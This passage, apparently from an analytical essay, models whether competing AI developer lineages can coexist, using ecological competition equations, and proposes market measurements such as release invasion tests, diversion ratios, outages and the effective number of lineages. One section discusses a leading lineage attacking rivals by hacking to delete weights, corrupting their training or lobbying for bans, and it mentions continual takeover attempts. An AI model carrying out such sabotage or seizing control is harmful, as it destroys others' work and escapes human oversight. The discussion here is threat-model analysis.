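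These coalitions could do little except divide up resources. Real developers could also share discoveries, refuse to supply the leader with chips, or ask governments to restrict it. Langley found that a full merger would work, because the merged agent could use all its members' resources at once. But the members would then count as a single lineage, so only one rival would have survived, and the others would have lost their independence.

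### Seizing or destroying a rival's resources

A leader might attack its rivals directly rather than wait for competition to exclude them. It could break into their computers and delete their weights, or secretly corrupt their training so that their models stop improving. It could also persuade a government to ban them or buy up the chips they need. The competition model leaves out most of these possibilities because it assumes that lineages affect each other through gradual changes in growth.

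The equations could represent steady attacks as an increase in α₂₁, the harm that each unit of the leader does to its rival. In the earlier pair with an overlap of 0.05 and a fitness ratio of 10, the leader at its full level took away half of the weaker lineage's intrinsic growth rate. If attacks took away another 60 per cent of that intrinsic rate, the weaker lineage's growth rate when rare would be −0.1 times its intrinsic rate, and it would die out even if it had its own customers and suppliers.

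The equations do not account for a single successful strike, because a lineage that has lost its weights, hardware and staff has no small remnant from which to regrow. Even if a strike were unlikely in any one year, the risk would accumulate. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a strike for 34 years is about half.

Some routes to dominance would probably take too long for a leader with a head start of months. Elections happen every few years, and cornering the chip market would require an enormous amount of money. Cyberattacks are faster, so rival developers' survival may depend more on their security than on their market niches. Defenders only slightly behind the leader would have their own capable AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. Openly released weights would survive most such attacks, but destroying the hardware that runs them could still stop their use.

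The expectation of a takeover could itself cause conflict. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, lists continual takeover attempts among the risks of a world with many powerful AIs. It also warns that rivals might attack first if they believed one project was about to take control. Several lineages could meet the ecological conditions for coexistence, with secure niches and nearly equal fitness, and still be lost in such a conflict.

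## Measurements that would show whether rival lineages can persist

Four quantities would help show whether AI lineages can coexist: how fast each one grows when rare, how its growth changes as its share rises, how much its expansion slows a rival's growth compared with its own, and how many sizable lineages remain over the years. Economists have measured parts of these, though not to test coexistence.

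### Growth when rare

The most direct test is to follow a lineage with a very small share of use while its rivals are well established. In a growing market, the test should measure the growth rate of the lineage's share rather than of its use.

Coexistence is more likely if each lineage's share grows, on average, when it is rare. The average should cover at least one major release by each leading rival, because a newcomer may grow only until its competitors respond. The average should also include entrants that failed. *State of AI* describes how Moonshot's models quickly grew to rival older open models, but a study that followed only such cases would find fast growth even if most newcomers disappeared.

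Subsidies can make a lineage that loses money look like a successful invader. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025. According to Demirer and colleagues, xAI did this through partnerships with coding apps and subsidized prices, and the model was free on one popular app, Roo Code. Free use shows that people like a model, but not that its lineage could earn enough to cover its costs. A better test would be whether customers keep using the model once they pay the full cost.

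The test also requires each leading lineage to be rare at some point, which seldom happens. It can happen when a leading lineage enters a platform where a rival is already established. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's Azure, which end in June 2025, only OpenAI's models were widely used. Microsoft later began selling Anthropic's models there. Anthropic's early growth on Azure would show whether it can win customers from a low base against an established OpenAI. It would not show whether Anthropic could afford to train new models if it were that small overall, because the company had revenue from elsewhere.

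### Model releases as invasion tests

A new model starts with almost no users among established competitors, so each major release is a rough invasion test. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studies three releases using daily OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. The method assumes that no other event, such as a large app joining the platform, changed demand at the same time, and that the release did not draw customers to OpenRouter or away from it.

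Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly displaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of the rival models that Fradkin compared did not visibly change. Use of two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grew quickly without visible losses for rivals, and Fradkin concludes that they expanded the market. However, he could not judge the long-run effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the version he observed was free and capped each customer's use.

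Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, later examined more releases on OpenRouter, comparing use in the 20 days before and after each one.

| Release in 2025 | What happened to other leading models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much use as the new model gained; rivals changed little |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
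| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear losses; total use grew along with the new model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Few or no visible losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Other leading models continued on their earlier trends |

On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular models fell steeply after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Since OpenAI's models dominated that platform, most of this movement was probably within one lineage too.

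A growing market can hide competition in these comparisons. In Fradkin's data, OpenRouter's volume rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion in three months. At that pace, the platform grows by about 43 per cent in 20 days, so a model whose use stays flat loses 30 per cent of its share. The models that stopped growing after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore have missed customers they would otherwise have gained. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues report that xAI took market share from Google and Anthropic with Grok Code Fast 1, although the leading models' token use stayed on trend.

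The Claude releases are less informative about competition between lineages. If a new model only replaces its predecessor, the lineage has not expanded, so the release can't show how rivals respond to expansion. The predecessor's decline also doesn't show that the lineage limits itself, just as a young oak replacing an old one doesn't show that oaks are crowded. The Gemini and Grok lineages did expand, so their releases are more useful. Those releases suggest low niche overlap over a few weeks, but not necessarily over several years.

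Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would give a random group of customers access to a new model and compare them with the rest. Developers could come close by releasing a model at different times on different cloud platforms, provided they did not base the order on expected demand.

### Growth as a lineage's share rises

If a stabilizing mechanism is operating, a lineage should grow more slowly, relative to the market, as its share rises. One could test this by plotting each lineage's relative growth over a quarter against its share at the start of that quarter. A downward slope favours coexistence if growth is also positive when the lineage's share is small. A flat line means that rarity brings no advantage. An upward slope suggests increasing returns, which could produce a priority effect.

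New products tend to produce a downward slope even without a niche difference. Fradkin found that use of a new model jumps at first and settles within a few weeks. Growth slows once most interested customers have tried the model, whatever its rivals do. Lineages that have lost share are therefore more informative, because one with a real advantage when rare should start growing again, whereas one that only benefited from novelty would not.

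Measurement error can also make a lineage seem to grow faster when it is rare. Suppose a lineage's true share is always 10 per cent, but the quarterly estimates alternate between 8 and 12 per cent. The lineage appears to grow by 50 per cent whenever its estimated share is low and to shrink by a third when it is high. A researcher could reduce this bias by measuring the starting share in a random half of the customers and growth in the other half.

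Adler and colleagues warn that when ecologists study small plots of land, ignoring individuals that arrive from outside makes species appear to limit themselves more than they do. The same could happen on OpenRouter if customers arrive after using a lineage elsewhere. An inflow of 1,000 customers a month doubles a group of 1,000 but adds 1 per cent to a group of 100,000, so growth looks faster when the lineage is rare on the platform.

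### The effect on a rival compared with the effect on itself

The Lotka–Volterra equations suggest a more complete measurement. For each of two lineages, a researcher would estimate how much per-capita growth falls with each extra unit of its own use and each extra unit of its rival's. Call these four slopes b, with the same subscripts as the competition coefficients, so that b₁₂ is the growth lineage 1 loses for each unit of lineage 2. Each slope is the intrinsic growth rate multiplied by the competition coefficient, so b₁₂ = r₁α₁₂. The intrinsic rates cancel out of the niche overlap:

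ρ = √(b₁₂b₂₁ / (b₁₁b₂₂))

They do not cancel out of the fitness ratio:

κ₁/κ₂ = (r₁/r₂) × √(b₂₁b₂₂ / (b₁₁b₁₂))

In an invented example, each extra trillion weekly tokens served by lineage 1 lowers its own monthly growth by 2 percentage points and lineage 2's by 1.5 points. Each extra trillion served by lineage 2 lowers its own growth by 3 points and lineage 1's by 1 point. The overlap is √(1 × 1.5 / (2 × 3)), or 0.5, so the lineages can coexist if the fitness ratio is between 0.5 and 2. If both would grow by 10 per cent a month without crowding, the ratio is 1.5 and both persist. If lineage 2 would grow by only 7 per cent, the ratio is 2.14 and it dies out. The result depends on intrinsic growth rates, which are hard to measure because no leading AI lineage is both rare and free of competitors.

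Errors in measuring use can also distort the slopes. Adler and colleagues point out that such errors tend to make competitors appear to limit themselves more, and each other less, than they really do. Suppose all four slopes are really 2, so the lineages have no niche difference. If errors raise the estimated effects of the lineages on themselves to 2.5 and lower those on each other to 1.5, the overlap appears to be 0.6. A researcher would then predict that the lineages could coexist at fitness ratios up to 1.67, but any fitness difference would actually lead to exclusion.

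Leaving out a shared influence can also make competitors appear to help each other, as when rising demand for AI makes both lineages grow. Adler and colleagues recommend experiments that control the number of competitors. When those are impossible, they suggest statistical methods such as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable here is an outside influence that changes one competitor's abundance and could affect the other only through competition. For AI, an accidental outage of one lineage might be an example.

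### Diversion ratios

Economists who study mergers often measure competition with diversion ratios. A diversion ratio is the share of the use lost by one product that moves to a particular rival. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines it for a small price increase as

diversion from k to j = −(change in demand for j) ÷ (change in demand for k)

Suppose a price increase for one model drives away 100 customers. Of these, 40 choose a rival lineage, 30 choose another model from the same developer, 10 choose a third lineage and 20 stop using AI. Diversion from the model to the first rival is 40 per cent. But the developer has lost only 70 customers, so diversion between the lineages is 40/70, or 57 per cent.

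A high diversion ratio between two lineages suggests that they depend on the same customers, but the ratio also depends on their sizes. Suppose three equally similar lineages have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the market. If the largest closes and all its customers switch in proportion to the sizes of the other two, 75 per cent go to the second and 25 per cent to the third. The third receives less only because it is smaller. Dividing actual diversion by the amount expected from size alone corrects for this. A result well below 1 from each lineage to the other would favour coexistence.

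In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat services, 11 of the 14 respondents who had made Claude their main service had come from ChatGPT. Diversion from ChatGPT to Claude is the share of people leaving ChatGPT who choose Claude, and this result does not measure it. ChatGPT would supply most of the people who switch to Claude if it simply had the most users to lose.

Diversion ratios are only a proxy for competition coefficients. A coefficient measures a lineage's effect on growth, which can depend on chips and investment as well as customers. If two lineages shared no customers but bid for the same scarce chips, diversion between them would be zero even though each slowed the other's growth. Diversion ratios also leave out how much each lineage limits its own growth, which the coexistence condition requires. They usually describe customers' choices over days or months,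 but losing a customer can affect a developer's ability to train a new model a year later.

### Price changes

Researchers usually estimate diversion from price changes, but the prices of closed models seldom change. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in 1.8 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 5.5 per cent for open models. They estimated how buyers respond to price among hosts of the same open model, so their estimate is of little use for measuring diversion between lineages.

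Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tried to overcome this by grouping each developer's models into flagship, balanced and cheap tiers and following the average price of each tier. He estimated that a 1 per cent price increase for one tier raises the use of another by 0.126 per cent if both are open or both are closed, but by 0.008 per cent if one is open and the other closed. Substitution is therefore about 15 times stronger within each group than between the two (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 49). If this is right, an open lineage and a closed one overlap less than two lineages of the same kind.

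The average price of a tier can fall because customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no developer has changed a price. Lisk corrected for this statistically, using the number and quality of competing products. He also had to assume how much AI use occurred outside OpenRouter, although varying this assumption hardly changed the ratio of 15. He tested only the division between open and closed models, which is a more important limitation for coexistence because other divisions, such as separate markets for coding and translation, could matter more.

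### Outages and withdrawals

An accidental outage removes a lineage for reasons unrelated to demand, so it is a brief version of an ecologist's removal experiment. The best example is from social media, where Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours in October 2021. In *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, Valet (2026) measured how many minutes of other services replaced each lost minute, which is similar to a diversion ratio. He used minute-by-minute records from the devices of 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain.

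Other social media and messaging services replaced the most time, but people spent much of the lost time off their devices, particularly in the United States. People who already used an alternative switched about ten times as much as those who did not. Switching also increased in the second half of the outage, and the heaviest users were still spending a smaller share of their time on the three services four weeks later. A short outage may therefore understate how many customers would move if a service disappeared permanently.

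No published study appears to have used an outage to measure diversion between AI lineages. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for DeepSeek rose by 109 per cent, to over 2.1 million, when ChatGPT had problems on 10 June 2025. But some people who searched for DeepSeek may not have used it, and others may have used it once and returned to ChatGPT the next day.

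An outage is also less useful if it affects several lineages together. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that all three services had problems on 3 September 2026, as did Google's Gemini for some users. On such a day, a customer who leaves ChatGPT may be unable to move to the service he would normally choose.

Researchers must also check that the people they study use the service that failed. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, tracked both the trades and the new code releases of automated traders on blockchains. It concludes that the traders used AI assistants to write and test programs that then ran without AI. Because these programs kept running during AI outages, trading activity alone would have wrongly suggested that the traders did not use AI.

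Automatic switching also complicates measurement. OpenRouter lets developers name a backup model, and it can send requests to another host of the same model. If Anthropic's own service fails, a request may still reach Claude through Amazon or Google, and a study should count this as use of the same lineage. The study should also separate customers who stay with their backup model from those who return as soon as the outage ends.

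Longer withdrawals give customers more time to move, but they are rare. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined one, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, by comparing software projects in programming languages that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, supported with projects in languages it did not. The ban had similar effects on both, so the study found no evidence that developers had moved to Copilot in large numbers. This is weak evidence about today's market, because Italian developers then had few other general-purpose models to choose from. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's technology at the time, so moving to it would not have been diversion to a rival lineage.

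Developers also withdraw old models, usually in favour of newer ones. *When the Model Retires* (2026) estimates that, among open-source applications, 89 per cent of migrations from retired Anthropic models happened only after the shutdown, compared with 66 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google. A study that ended on the shutdown date would therefore miss most of the switching. If researchers also recorded which model each application chose next, they could compare switching within a lineage with switching to its rivals.

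Customers may move slowly because switching is difficult. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists accumulated chat histories, specialized tools, access permissions and tests designed around one model's behaviour as obstacles. Customers may still switch if the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Diversion measured over a few hours could therefore differ greatly from diversion measured over a year.

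### Customers who use several models

Valet's results suggest that people switch more readily if they already use an alternative, so it matters how many AI customers already use more than one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. However, most of the firms that used several models in June 2025 put more than 90 per cent of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were experimenting, although a substantial minority put at least 15 per cent of their use on a second model.

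These figures probably overstate how many firms used several lineages, because a firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using more than one model. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code sent substantial traffic to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But each app has many users, so its traffic could be mixed even if every user stayed with one model.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, only 17.6 per cent of 170 respondents used a single chat service. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more services tended to be less satisfied with Claude (correlation −0.39). Some may have been looking for a replacement rather than using different services for different tasks.

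The number of models that customers use is weak evidence for separate niches. Stronger evidence would be that the same customers keep sending different kinds of work to different lineages after new releases and price cuts. Lineages could still coexist if each customer used one model almost exclusively, since different groups could reliably prefer different lineages. But if customers are only slow to switch, their loyalty to other lineages gives a rare lineage no advantage.

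### The effective number of lineages

The usual formula for the effective number of lineages is

1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Three lineages with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent have an effective number of 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. Raman and colleagues used this formula to find a 2.7-fold rise in the effective number of developers on OpenRouter. The effective number of models rose 2.4-fold over the same period.

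The result depends on the formula and on what counts as a competitor. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied requests for open-weight models. The effective number in its data is about 5.0 with the formula above, but 6.55 with another common formula that gives more weight to small shares. The two most popular entries, which together received 57 per cent of requests, were both from DeepSeek. Counting them as one lineage reduces the 5.0 to about 2.7, and combining the entries from Alibaba's Qwen family would reduce it further.

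A high effective number of lineages is evidence for coexistence only if it lasts for years and the same lineages remain. The number can rise while one lineage replaces another. If a newcomer's share grows from 20 to 50 to 80 per cent against a single rival, the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2 and then falls back to 1.5. Measurements that stopped halfway would show only growing diversity. The number can also stay high if new entrants keep replacing those that fail, or if investors keep supporting lineages that lose money. Even when both conditions hold, two closely matched lineages with no niche difference could survive for decades before one disappeared.

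The increase on OpenRouter therefore does not show that coexistence there is stable. It would be better to track each lineage separately, including its losses, and record whether lineages that fell to a small share later grew again without new subsidies.

### Selected customers, uncertain estimates and independent tests

Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, and researchers disagree about how typical the platform's usage is. *State of AI*, which OpenRouter staff helped write, describes the platform as representative and notes that more than half of its use comes from outside the United States. Demirer and colleagues point out that its customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers. Fradkin adds that the data leave out ChatGPT's own app and some popular coding tools, such as Cursor. Raman and colleagues note that the platform chooses the model automatically for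 some requests, so not every change in use reflects a customer's decision.

Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so newcomers probably grow faster there than elsewhere, which could make a rare lineage's prospects look too good. Diversion between lineages is probably also higher, and that could make the same prospects look too bad. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements with large companies and ordinary consumers before drawing conclusions about the whole market.

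Even with good data, a small change in method can reverse a prediction. *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour* (Armitage, 2024) reanalysed an experiment on annual plants under normal and reduced rainfall. The original study predicted that reduced rainfall would change whether the two species could coexist in 10 of 15 pairs. Armitage tried other equations for competition, and three predicted data withheld from the fitting better than the original equation did. With one of these three, reduced rainfall was more likely than not to change the outcome in only four pairs, two of which were not among the original ten.

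Armitage also kept the original equation but accounted for the uncertainty in its estimates. The data clearly supported either coexistence or exclusion for only 9 of the 30 predictions (15 pairs in two conditions). For most of the others, both outcomes remained plausible. He recommends reporting the probability of coexistence instead of a yes or no.

The same approach would suit AI lineages. Suppose a study estimates an overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 1.5, which is within the limit of 1.67. If each estimate has an independent standard error of about 20 per cent, the probability of coexistence is only about 64 per cent, so a report that said only "they coexist" would omit a roughly one-in-three chance of exclusion.

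Adler and colleagues recommend testing models with independent data, preferably under conditions that the original data did not cover. In ecology, this can mean removing a competitor and checking whether the others respond as predicted. For AI, a researcher could estimate the coefficients from ordinary weeks, publish a forecast for the next outage or major release, and compare it with what happens. A useful forecast would give each lineage's expected use in the following week and a year later.

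Researchers could test forecasts more often for AI lineages than for slow-growing plants, because there are several major AI releases a year. Each release also changes the competitors, so forecasts that stayed accurate through several releases would be much stronger evidence than a close fit to past data.

### Results that would distinguish the outcomes

The table applies to two lineages and assumes researchers have corrected for market growth and subsidies. The measurements in the first and third rows test the coexistence condition directly, while the others provide supporting evidence.

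| Measurement | Coexistence | Exclusion | Priority effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of each lineage's share when it is rare | Positive for both | Positive for only one | Negative for both |
| Growth as a lineage's share rises | Slows, and recovers if the lineage shrinks | The same lineage grows faster at every share | Speeds up |
| Each lineage's effect on its rival divided by its effect on itself | Below 1 for both | Above 1 for the stronger lineage and below 1 for the weaker | Above 1 for both |
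| Diversion after a long outage, compared with what size alone predicts | Low in both directions | High, and customers of the weaker lineage do not return | High, and customers stay with whichever lineage is then larger |
| Effective number of lineages over several years | Stays above 1, with both lineages present | Falls to 1, and the same lineage wins from any starting share | Falls to 1, and the winner depends on the starting shares |
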